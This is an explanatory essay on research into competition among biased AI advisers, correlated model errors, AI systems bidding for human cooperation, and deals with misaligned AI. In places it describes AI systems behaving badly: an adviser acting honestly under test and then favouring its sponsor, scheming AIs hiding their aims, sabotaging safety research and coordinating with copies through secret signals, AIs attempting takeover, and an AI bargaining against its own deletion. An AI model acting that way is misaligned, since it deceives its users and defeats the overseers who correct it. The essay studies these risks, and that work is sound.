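A person who relies on an AI system for advice may worry more about its bias than its price, since the system could steer them towards whatever suits its developer or itself. A second adviser might help even if it is also biased, as long as its bias is different. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) work out when this is true.

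In the model, the user has to choose an action without knowing some fact about the world, such as what is wrong with a patient. Several AI advisers have information about that fact. Each adviser has a utility function that scores every combination of action and fact from 0 to 1, according to how much the adviser likes it. Before any conversation starts, each adviser commits to a rule for how it will respond at every point. The user learns the rules, questions the advisers and then acts. The advisers charge no fee and care only about what the user does.

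The paper mostly treats developers as choosing the rules by training and releasing a model, but it also allows for misaligned AI systems choosing them.

### A weighted average of biases

None of the advisers has to share the user's aims. The condition is that some weighted average of their utilities, plus a constant, comes within *e* of the user's utility for every action and every fact:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *e*

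Here *u* is the user's utility, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the advisers' utilities, *a* is the action and *y* is the fact. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one. The constant *c* does not change anyone's preferences, because it adds the same amount to every outcome. The user never has to calculate this average or know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

If the condition holds, the user does at most 2*e* worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, one with the same information as the others and exactly the user's aims. This is true in every equilibrium, where no adviser could do better by changing its own rule alone. If the user consults all the advisers at once, the result also requires that the outcome be the same whichever adviser switches to the perfectly aligned rule. This requirement is met if the aligned rule would lead the user to the best action, because the user would then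 take that action whichever adviser recommended it.

To prove this, let *V* be what the user would get on average with a perfectly aligned adviser, and *E* what they get in some equilibrium. Suppose one adviser switched to the perfectly aligned rule. The user would then get at least *V*, because they could ignore the others. But no adviser prefers this outcome to the equilibrium, or it would already have switched. The weighted average of the advisers' utilities therefore can't be higher after the switch than before it. Since that average plus a constant *c* is within *e* of the user's utility, the average is at least *V* − *c* − *e* after the switch and at most *E* − *c* + *e* before it. So *V* − *e* ≤ *E* + *e*, and *E* is at least *V* − 2*e*.

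If the user were doing any worse than this, at least one of the biased advisers would gain by giving better advice.

Another version of the model is closer to an outside option. The user tests all the advisers, picks the one that gives the best results on average and deals only with that one. The guarantee is again 2*e* and no longer needs the extra requirement, because a user with a single adviser gets the same outcome from the perfectly aligned rule whichever adviser offers it. The advisers that aren't picked are still affected by what the user does, so they have a reason to offer a better rule.

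Competition between biased advisers can make the user's result almost as good as possible, as it can with binding bids from two AI systems, because the rivals commit themselves before the user chooses.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

The paper's example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies. Each system's utility is the doctor's utility, plus a bonus *b* if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If there are two sponsors and every treatment uses exactly one of their drugs, exactly one adviser gets the bonus. The average of the advisers' utilities is then the doctor's utility plus *b*/2, whatever the doctor prescribes. Adding a constant of −*b*/2 makes the average equal to the doctor's utility, so *e* is zero.

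Suppose the right drug is worth 80 to a patient and the wrong one 60. Drug A is right for 60 percent of patients, and the bonus is 30. (These scores are larger than the paper's to make the arithmetic easier.) The adviser that favours drug A would benefit from the doctor prescribing it every time. Patients would then get 72 on average, and the adviser would score 102. Honest advice would give patients 80 but the adviser 98, because it would get the bonus for only 60 percent of them. Without a rival adviser, the doctor would get 72, the same as from prescribing drug A to everyone without advice.

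The adviser that favours drug B scores only 72 in that situation. If it gives honest advice instead, the doctor chooses that adviser, patients get 80 and the adviser scores 92. The first adviser can't win the doctor back with anything worse than honest advice, so patients still get 80.

Now suppose both advisers favour drug A. Each scores 102 if the doctor always prescribes it and 98 under honest advice, so neither has a reason to be honest, and patients stay at 72. In the formula, the average bias is *b* for drug A and zero for drug B. The best constant leaves a gap of *b*/2 for each drug, so *e* equals *b*/2 and the guarantee weakens to a loss of at most *b*.

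| Advisers and treatments | *e* | Most the doctor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Two advisers favour different drugs, and every treatment uses one of them | 0 | 0 |
| Two advisers favour different drugs, but some patients need neither | *b*/4 | *b*/2 |
| Two advisers favour the same drug | *b*/2 | *b* |
| One adviser | *b*/2 | *b* |

The last two rows are the same, so a second adviser with the same bias adds nothing to the guarantee. In the second row, the two companies' biases still cancel out in the choice between their drugs, but both advisers are biased toward prescribing a drug over prescribing nothing.

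Biases of different sizes can still cancel. If one sponsor's bonus is three times the other's, a weight of a quarter on the more biased adviser and three quarters on the other brings *e* back to zero.

### How well the averages fit

To see whether *e* might be small in practice, Collina and colleagues took 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They told an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to score each action from 0 to 100 as an ordinary person with common sense would, and used these scores as the user's utility. A larger model then reworded the instruction in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini's scores under each wording became one adviser. In a second test, the user's utility was the average human rating of films in the MovieLens dataset, and the advisers again came from 100 wordings of one prompt. The researchers found the best weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

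With all 100 advisers available, the best non-negative weights reduced the squared error by about 52 percent on ETHICS and 75 percent on MovieLens, compared with the best single adviser. On MovieLens the reduction was 71 percent when the weights had to add up to one. Plain averaging did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. The best weights used only about 18 of the 100 advisers on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. The findings were similar when the prompts described different characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

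One model played all the advisers in these tests, and on ETHICS it played the user as well. The tests therefore show the effect of varying instructions, which may be quite different from the effect of rival companies training their own models. A third test, closer to a real market, used OpinionQA, which contains answers to Pew Research surveys from people and from nine language models. For samples of 50 respondents per survey, the best non-negative combination of models consistently matched people's answers better than the best single model, and the match generally improved as the researchers added models.

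All three tests measured the average error, but the guarantee depends on the largest error for any action and any fact. A combination of advisers could fit the doctor's preferences well for 99 treatments and badly for the one that every sponsor sells. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the five researchers, acknowledges that a small average error is necessary but not sufficient. It also found that models fitted some groups worse than others, and that very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest political group to fit.

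The researchers also simulated the version in which the user picks one adviser. Five or six advisers had fixed preferences over a few actions. Some preferences were invented, and others came from the ratings of people who love a particular film genre. An unpicked adviser could take over by offering a rule that both it and the user preferred to the current one, and the process ended when no adviser could do this. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. Even there, the user never did worse than the guarantee allows, though in some cases they did no better. Going from one adviser to two usually brought a large improvement. But the advisers were tables of numbers whose best replies a computer could calculate, so we can't tell from the simulation whether actual developers or AI systems would compete in the same way.

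### Rules that change after the test

The guarantee assumes that advisers fix their conduct in advance. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training a model takes a lot of time and money, which gives users a chance to learn how it behaves. But what users learn in one setting may not hold in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences shift substantially with the context of use, far more than with the wording of the question or the order of the options. A doctor who tests an adviser on textbook cases, for example, might get different advice on the ward.

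Test results can also go out of date. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with exceptions, and several of its results for leading models did not hold up six weeks later with the same prompts and software. In at least one case, the newer model had stopped making the mistake. That is good for users, but the earlier test was no longer a guide to the model they were using.

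Deliberate change would be worse. An adviser might give honest advice during the trial, then go back to favouring its sponsor once the doctor has signed up. The doctor could then rely on its offer no more than on a bid that the bidder can reopen later. A developer could do this with an unannounced update, and a misaligned AI that could tell when it was being tested might do it without one. Collina and colleagues expect that models that don't assume commitment may become more relevant as AI agents change more over time.

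The user must also be able to judge the advisers. A doctor can compare advice with results for common illnesses, but would need years to do so for rare ones. The paper has a version for a less capable user, who honestly reports their beliefs in every round and usually picks the best action. It relies on long conversations to bring the user's beliefs close to the truth. For a choice between two actions, its formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to get the user's estimates within a tenth of the scale with 95 percent probability. Real conversations would probably reach that accuracy much sooner, but the proof doesn't show this.

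Someone who cannot judge the advisers might ask another AI system to do it. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A judge that shares the advisers' bias is likely to miss it.

Advisers also have to take account of their rivals. The paper shows why with a judge who scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, but their utilities add up to the judge's, so *e* is zero. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent along with half of the guilty ones. The judge, who breaks ties in favour of acquittal, then averages 5/3 instead of 2. Convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer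 would give the same average.

A user may gain nothing by collecting opinions from advisers that ignore each other. Developers watch their competitors and can retrain their models in response. But an AI system whose aims came from a training accident did not choose them with a rival in mind, and it would have to work out by itself that a better offer could win the user over.

The follow-up paper drops the assumption that there is only one user, or many who all want the same thing. Suppose two users need the same information. One developer would like to inform the first user but cares more about keeping the second uninformed, and the other developer has the opposite preferences. If each must release a single model for everyone, both may prefer a model that reveals nothing. If they can tailor their models to each user, the guarantee holds again. Collina and colleagues compare the single model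 to open models and anonymous access, and the tailored models to chatbots that remember their users.

Finally, the advisers must choose their rules independently, since a secret agreement with side payments could make bad advice profitable for all of them. But advisers with the same bias can fail the user even without an agreement, as in the example of the two advisers favouring drug A.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

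Adding advisers helps when their biases are independent. The paper considers developers who all aim at the user's utility and miss it at random. With ten actions, ten possible facts and equal weights, 415 such advisers would be enough to bring *e* down to 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights. But adding advisers does not remove a bias they all share, because it stays in every weighted average.

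Models from different developers seem to share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

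Switching to another developer's model made little difference. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in the first set, and 7 points more often in the second. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar pattern among 15 newer models. On a mix of questions, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers.

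Comparing models in pairs may also understate the problem, because the user needs at least one adviser to get the answer right. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed on 17, or about 5 percent. The correlations between pairs would have predicted about 2 percent. The count is small, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models got only 84 percent right, while the best single model got 91 percent. A user who could identify the best adviser would therefore have done better by following it than by following the majority.

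Forecasts show the same tendency. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on difficult science questions, but there were only 12 such questions and the result was not statistically significant.

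Shared mistakes do not necessarily make *e* larger. The guarantee compares the user with someone whose perfectly aligned adviser has the same information as the others. If every adviser wrongly believes that a drug is safe, so does the aligned one, and the guarantee still holds even though the patient gets the wrong drug. A preference that the advisers share and the user does not would make *e* larger. The studies of errors cannot show whether the errors come from shared preferences or shared gaps in knowledge. Gaps in knowledge seem more likely, because it is hard to see why a model would prefer a wrong answer about maths or Colombian law.

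### Do they want the same things?

The evidence on preferences is thinner. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models made choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models. Models this similar may share biases that don't cancel. However, their average also correlated at 0.99 with that of 47 human participants, and a preference that advisers share with the user does no harm.

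*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) is less reassuring, because it found that most leading models come closest to the same profile of values, which lies outside the natural human range. Both findings can be true, since a correlation doesn't measure how extreme a profile is. The models may rank values in much the same order as people but hold them in an exaggerated form. If they all exaggerate in the same direction, no weighted average will remove the exaggeration.

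Some claims about how alike models are may be too strong. Earlier research described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models give nearly the same answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three main results from that research and found that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, and they left open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

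None of these studies measured commercial bias, which is the kind the doctor has to worry about. Rival companies sell different products, so competition may cancel a developer's preference for its own product better than it cancels other biases. But all the companies may want users to rely on AI more than is good for the users, just as both drug companies would rather the doctor prescribe something than nothing.

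A user who already has two advisers with the same bias should look for one with a different bias, even if that bias is stronger. In the doctor's case, a third adviser that favours drug B would bring *e* back to zero even if its bonus were three times as large as those of the other two.

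## AI systems bidding for human cooperation

The advisers in the drug example wanted only a prescription from the doctor. A misaligned AI might also want labour, electricity or new chips, which for now it can get only with people's help. If two such systems needed this help, they might bid for it. In the earlier example of binding bids, an AI got nothing if the person chose its rival. An AI that can manage mostly without people would stop bidding much sooner.

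Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out where AI systems' bids for human cooperation would stop. The preprint examines the hope that people will stay better off than they were before AI because AI systems will need them, whatever those systems care about. Mohseni argues that this hope fails once AI is capable enough, and that competition among AI systems doesn't prevent this.

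### One AI with most of the bargaining power

In the model, people and an AI divide all resources, such as land, energy and materials. (The 100 units in earlier examples were only the gain from a deal.) People get a share *x* and the AI keeps 1 − *x*. People need at least a share *m* to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure working. If they get it, the AI achieves *k*(1 − *x*) of whatever it is trying to do, where *k* is its capability. If they get less, it achieves only a fraction *t* of that, where *t* is its *self-sufficiency*, the part of its output that it could produce without human cooperation. Mohseni sets *m* at 5 percent in his examples, which is an assumption rather than an estimate.

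People's own payoff is 1 − exp(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of the resources and *s* measures how much they can do with a given amount. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, which gives a payoff of about 0.63. AI raises *s* because it lets people do more with the same resources. If *s* rises to 10, people can match their old payoff with a tenth of the resources, because *sx* is then 1 again. This break-even share, *x*ₕ, is therefore 0.1.

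Suppose a single AI does not care about people at all and has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it can wait much longer than they can. Mohseni proves that if the AI does better with human help than without it, people end up with either what the minimum share gives them or what they would have if cooperation ended, whichever is larger.

That disagreement payoff can be lower than what people had before AI, since an AI that stops cooperating may still outbid them for land and energy, or fight them. If people would lose half their old payoff without a deal, they will accept 5 percent of the resources, which gives them about 62 percent of that payoff, and the AI has no reason to offer more. If they would lose only a fifth, they can refuse 5 percent, and the AI has to offer about 7 percent. Either way they are worse off than before AI, and this can happen even if the AI cannot produce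 anything without them.

### Where the bidding stops

Now let a second, equally capable AI bid for the same people, who can work with only one of them. The winner achieves *k*(1 − *x*). The loser has to do without human help and achieves *kt*. Winning is therefore worthwhile only if 1 − *x* is greater than *t*, so no AI will bid more than

*x* = 1 − *t*.

Suppose *t* is 0.6 and the first AI bids 5 percent. The second can produce 60 percent of its full output by losing, or 94 percent by winning with a bid of 6. It bids 6, the first AI responds, and the bids rise to 40 percent, where the winner does no better than the loser. A third or a tenth bidder would stop at the same point. (As before, the bids have to be binding and come before people commit themselves.)

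The table uses *s* = 10 and a minimum share of 5 percent, and assumes that people would lose half their old payoff without a deal. Payoffs are percentages of what people had before AI.

| AI's self-sufficiency | Highest bid | People's payoff, one AI with nearly all the bargaining power | People's payoff, competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 62 | 158 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 62 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 62 | 137 |
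| 0.9 | 10% | 62 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 62 | 62 |
| 0.97 | none | 50 | 50 |

A second bidder more than doubles people's payoff while the AI systems still need them a fair amount, but it adds nothing once the systems' self-sufficiency reaches 0.95. Beyond that point, the most an AI would pay is less than the minimum that keeps people productive, so it pays nothing. People are almost as well off at a self-sufficiency of 0.6 as at 0.2, even though the highest bid has halved, and they lose most of their advantage between 0.8 and 0.95.

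The break-even point depends on *s*. If *s* were 3, people would need a third of the resources to break even, and bids would fall below that once self-sufficiency passed two thirds. If *s* were 100, people would need only 1 percent, and bids would keep them better off than before until self-sufficiency reached 0.95, when the minimum share would end the bidding.

Capability does not affect the ceiling, because *k* multiplies the winner's and the loser's results equally. An AI a thousand times as capable would bid the same share if it needed people to the same degree.

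Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62.3 percent of them, some division of resources would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other. But people ended up better off than before AI, without the AI caring about them, in only 36.8 percent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference, so in this model rival bidders could do the most good in the 25.5 percent of combinations that make up that gap. Mohseni chose the parameter ranges himself and warns that these percentages are not probabilities.

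People also gain leverage if they can make an AI lose something when talks fail, for instance by shutting down some of its servers. Let *g* be this loss as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help. The most a single AI would concede then rises from 1 − *t* to 1 − *t* + *g*. The same should apply to bidding if people can impose the loss on every AI they turn down. If *t*, the AI's self-sufficiency, is 0.95, a *g* of 0.1 would raise the ceiling from 5 percent to 15 percent, which is enough.

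This is a threat, though, with the usual problem that people may not want to carry it out. It also weakens as AI improves, unless the damage people can do grows too. Destroying 10 units of output is a 10 percent loss to an AI that could produce 100, but only 1 percent to one that could produce 1,000.

### Will AI systems stop needing people?

Mohseni assumes that self-sufficiency rises with capability, but the model can't test this assumption. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers some support. It models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. Wages there approach the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and labour's share of income goes to zero.

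But people's income can hold steady or rise even as their share shrinks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that total wages in Restrepo's model end up at least as high as before. In Mohseni's terms, people could do well on a tiny share if *s* were high enough, provided the AI still had a reason to leave them that share.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions whether computing will take over all essential work. Seeing, moving and handling objects come easily to people but often need far more computing power than mathematics does. If the physical work that growth depends on needs enough computing power, people could keep doing it for a very long time, or forever if the supply of computing is limited. Self-sufficiency might then level off at, say, 0.8, and bids from rival AI systems could keep people well off indefinitely.

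In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee, a journalist, thinks it might never happen. Even if Cotra is right, AI systems might still produce much more with human help. If they could produce only 30 percent of their full output alone, they would bid as much as 70 percent of the resources for that help.

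Good wages in the meantime would be weak evidence that people will stay needed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that for given amounts of labour and capital, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. The table shows a similar late drop, but for a different reason.

### Copies that don't compete

Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AI systems that one developer runs, may bargain as a single party. Suppose two copies both want as many mathematical theorems proved as possible, no matter which of them proves them. One has hired people for 5 percent of the resources. The other may be able to win them by offering 10 percent, but they are already working toward its goal, and the higher offer would leave fewer resources for proving theorems, so it doesn't bid. Without competing bids, at a self-sufficiency of 0.6, people would get 62 percent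 of their old payoff instead of 155 percent.

Copies might still compete if each wanted resources for itself. The same weights can run under different instructions, so a copy working for one firm may have a different aim from a copy working for another. An AI has reason to compete only if the other's winning would be a loss by its own standards.

A commenter on Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) expects large numbers of AI systems to have identical goals and communicate very fast, which in the extreme would make them one enormous mind. If so, there could be millions of AI systems but very few bidders. Mohseni's model provides no evidence for or against this prediction.

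### People who undercut each other

The ceiling also assumes that humanity sells its cooperation as a single party. Suppose instead that one AI needs electricity and several countries could supply it. Each country names its terms, and the AI buys from whichever asks for the least. If the winning country gets more than it would have without a deal, another country can ask for slightly less and win the sale. Mohseni proves that if the suppliers are identical, the price falls until each has only its disagreement payoff, which in the example is half of what it had before AI.

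Even if the AI cannot run for an hour without the electricity, its dependence makes no difference here because it does not depend on any particular country. If one country would keep 50 percent of its old payoff without a deal and another would keep 70 percent, the first can hold out for nearly 70 percent, which still leaves it worse off than before AI.

When several AI systems face several groups of people, the outcome should depend on which side is scarcer. If three AI systems each need a partner and only two countries can help, one AI will be left without one, so it has reason to bid up to its limit. If there are three countries and two AI systems, one country has reason to accept very little. Doubling the number of AI systems may therefore help people even when all the systems are already far from self-sufficient, but only if not too many countries are willing to help.

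Suppliers can avoid undercutting each other by acting as one, or by controlling something the AI cannot get elsewhere. The benefit then goes to them and not necessarily to everyone else. Mohseni computed an example in which 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. Even if the AI does not care about this group, the group stays better off than before AI until the AI's self-sufficiency reaches 0.92.

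As self-sufficiency rises, the other 95 percent need the AI to care about them much earlier. On a scale from 0 (the AI cares only about its own goal) to 1 (it cares only about people), they need 0.81 when self-sufficiency is 0.5. But this gap comes from assuming that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose if cooperation ends. When Mohseni gave them the small group's values for both, they needed no care from the AI at that level of self-sufficiency. The undercutting result is proven, but the example shows only what could happen if the majority were also weaker in these other ways.

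### Comparative advantage

The best-known economic objection is that people can earn a good living even if AI is better than they are at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) gives an example in which a certain amount of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work in an hour, while a human doctor does only $200 worth. The same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use it for engineering and leave medicine to the doctor, who has a comparative advantage in it.

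Mohseni replies that this proves only that people add something, and that they also have to add more than they need to receive. In Smith's example, the AI produces $2,000 alone and $2,200 with the doctor, so its self-sufficiency is about 0.91. The most it would pay for the doctor's help is $200, or 9 percent of the total. If people need 10 percent to be as well off as before AI, that is slightly too little. If the doctor's hour added $400 instead, the maximum would be about 17 percent, which is more than enough. A doctor can insist on the maximum only if no other doctor will work for less.

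This reply follows from Mohseni's proofs, but the proofs don't show how much human work will add. Smith's argument is also more cautious than his headline suggests. It works as long as AI faces a limit that people don't, such as the supply of chips. But AI and people both need energy and land, and Smith accepts that AI could become valuable enough for its owners to price people out of them. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they lost that work when city land and the time people spent looking after them had more profitable uses. When Smith reposted the essay about two years later, he called for some legal limit on data centres so that they leave enough energy and land for people.

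### AI systems that have enough

An AI might also have a goal that it can achieve without using all the resources. Suppose an AI with a self-sufficiency of 0.95 needs only 80 percent of its maximum output and has no use for more. It could produce that alone and leave people nearly 16 percent of the resources, well above the 10 percent they need. It would have no reason to bid for their help or to take what they have.

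Mohseni accepts that such goals change the result. With a fully self-sufficient AI, people can stay as well off as before only if it cares about them to some degree. For *s* = 10, the formula gives a minimum level of care of 0.14 when capability is 1, 0.94 at 100 and 0.99 at 1,000. These figures depend on the units of measurement, and they rise towards 1 only if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI as its capability grows, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. There are well-known arguments that more resources would help with almost any open-ended goal, but he acknowledges that the premise could be false.

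In the simulated cases where self-sufficiency, bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of resources grew with capability, and 0.51 if it didn't. So the claim that people need a nearly perfectly aligned AI depends on the assumption that resources become more valuable as capability grows. The claim that an AI will give people nothing if it doesn't need them, doesn't care about them and has a use for every resource doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

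Besides having enough to live on, people may want to be able to correct an AI. Mohseni proves that if no amount of consumption would make up for losing that ability, even a very powerful AI with a limited goal needs to care about people to some degree. The more often people would correct it, the more it has to care about them to accept this. This result depends on an assumption about what people value, and someone who wanted only a comfortable life would need less care from the AI.

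### Being left alone

Barnett argues that as AI systems grow more powerful, harming people will become easier for them but also less important. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of anyone else's plans today, so few people have a reason to act against them. Barnett expects that humans could at least have a comfortable retirement.

In a reply, Mohseni distinguishes the end of mutual benefit from harm. If an AI can get everything it wants without affecting what people have, people lose nothing when cooperation ends. They can turn down a bid of 5 percent and keep their old payoff, so the last rows of the table would show 100 instead of 62 or 50. The ceiling on bids is proven, but the claim that people end up worse off than before also requires the assumption that they lose something if they and the AI fail to agree.

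That assumption does not require a war, because an AI that wants land or electricity can bid up the price until people can afford less. More AI systems could make this worse, since rivals that bid against each other for human help may also bid against people for energy. Barnett thinks people would fare better than wild animals in this position because they can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. He adds that AI systems may want a norm against harming the less capable, since each could one day face a more capable successor. The same commenter objects that the AI systems could instead agree among themselves to take what people own.

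### Who enforces the law

Another hope is that people could live off their property, like retirees, under laws that AI systems also obey. Mohseni replies that contracts and property rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. The gain from trading with people disappears as self-sufficiency approaches 1. Only penalties can then deter the AI, and if it is fully self-sufficient, they must take away a larger share of its potential output than people need. If people need 10 percent (*s* = 10), a 5 percent penalty would be too small and a 15 percent penalty could be enough.

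The size of the necessary penalty follows from a proof, but Mohseni only assumes that penalties will shrink relative to what the AI can produce. This seems plausible if people have to impose penalties by shutting down servers or cutting off power. It is less clear if AI systems need the same property law to trade with one another, because an AI that broke the law could then lose its other business, and that loss would grow with the AI economy.

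Mohseni answers that if law still binds an AI after people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be another AI or some constraint inside the AI itself. People would then depend on whether the enforcing AI cared about them, or on whether the constraint held. This is an argument about enforcement, not a result of the model. It doesn't rule out that AI systems would enforce the law to protect themselves, and that people's property would be safe because an exception allowing its seizure would be hard to limit to people.

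## Offering a deal to a misaligned AI when a second one is available

What an AI offers in return for human help is worth little if nobody can hold the AI to it. The AI has a similar worry about people, who own the computers it runs on and can delete it. Some researchers still think people should offer deals to misaligned AI systems, mainly to get honest work from them or to find out what they want. Most proposals involve one AI at a time, so we have to infer the effect of adding a second from what each side could get without a deal.

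### Paying an AI to stop hiding

In 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out a detailed plan in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer is an AI that hides its aims and works against its developer when it thinks it can get away with it. An early schemer is too weak to have more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. It could still sabotage safety research or write insecure software, which might help a later, stronger AI take over.

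The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could put the money to any harmless use, such as supporting a cause it cares about or buying computing time to work out what it values. In return, the AI would demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage, report security flaws and reveal any secret signals that its copies use to coordinate. Most of the money would stay in escrow until investigators had good enough tools to check whether the AI had kept its word.

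An early scheming AI could refuse the deal and wait, but its developer will probably replace it with a more capable model. That successor may have quite different goals, especially if the developer changes the training data. The AI could secretly try to give the successor its own goals, though the developer failed to give the AI the goals it intended, even without having to hide the attempt. The AI could also help the successor take over and hope for a reward, but it can't agree on terms with a system that doesn't exist yet.

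The AI's remaining option is to attempt a takeover itself. If control of all future resources is worth 100 units and the AI has a 1 percent chance of getting it, the attempt is worth 1 unit. An AI that cared only about the expected amount would accept any offer above 1 if it were sure people would keep their promise. If it thought they were only 30 percent likely to do so, they would have to promise more than 3.3. For an AI with a 20 percent chance of success, the same doubt raises the minimum from 20 to about 67. Redwood Research accepts that people can make up for doubt with a larger offer, but warns that an implausibly large one may be even harder to believe. An AI that has little use for more than a few units would settle for much less.

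### How a takeover attempt affects the price

Another proposal for trading with misaligned AI bases the terms on each side's best alternative to a deal. In one of its examples, an AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over if it tries, and a further 10 percent chance of destroying the world by accident. The AI offers not to try if people agree not to delete it, and suggests that people keep 75 percent of everything and give it the other 25 percent.

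The figures are only illustrative, but they match the split-the-difference rule exactly. A takeover attempt is worth 20 to the AI and leaves people with 70 on average, so a deal saves 10, and splitting that evenly gives the AI 25 and people 75. But the AI has to end the talks to attempt a takeover, which makes the attempt an outside option. If people stay in control during the talks, the AI gains nothing by holding out, so an offer slightly above 20 should be enough, and people would keep almost 80.

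If a second AI helped guard the data centre and cut the first AI's chance of success from 20 percent to 5 percent, people would have to offer the first AI only a little more than 5 percent of what success would be worth to it. The second AI could therefore reduce the necessary offer by about 15 percentage points without doing any of the first one's work. But if the second AI were also misaligned and had its own 20 percent chance of success, it could ask for the same deal, and people might have to compensate both.

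To bargain, the AI might have to admit that it is misaligned, and the developer might have to describe its security. Each could then use what it learned against the other. The proposal addresses this with a "negotiation box", in which two AI delegates, one trusted by each side, would bargain in private. Only the result would leave the box, and the delegates' memories would be wiped. Nobody knows how to build such a box yet. The first AI would have more reason to insist on one if the developer had a second system, because the developer could then learn what it needed and leave the negotiation.

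### Rights to trade and own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Under current law, a developer owns its AI and everything the AI earns, and may delete it at any time. Threatening a misaligned AI with punishment therefore does little, since it already expects people to shut it down or retrain it. These rights would let it benefit from good behaviour and give it something to lose.

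The argument starts from a game in which humanity and an AI each decide whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack.

Contracts add a series of small trades, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Trading is then the best choice for a side that expects the other to trade, but attacking is still better if it expects an attack.

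Salib and Goldstein leave out the loss from delay and say that including it would generally just require more trades. However, if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, compared with 5,000 from attacking. Trading can beat attacking only if the loss per trade is below 0.06 percent. An AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being replaced after each trade has the same problem. Even with no loss from delay, an early schemer that expects to last six months would need to make about nine such trades a day to reach 5,000.

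They also treat all AI systems as one player. If people had a second AI to trade with, they would lose less by cheating the first, which would make their promises to the first harder to believe. The second AI could help restore trust by refusing to deal with people who had cheated, but only if it could find out about the cheating and took it as a warning about its own contracts.

They don't propose giving AI systems rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because they think those rights would reduce safety.

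### A lab or a government instead of all humanity

The first advanced AI is more likely to face a particular company or government than humanity as a whole. A draft extension of Salib and Goldstein's game therefore makes the human player a single company or government. In each pair of payoffs below, the human side's payoff comes first.

| Human player | Both attack | Only the AI attacks | Only the humans attack | Neither attacks |
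|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, original game | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 0 | 3,000 / 3,000 |
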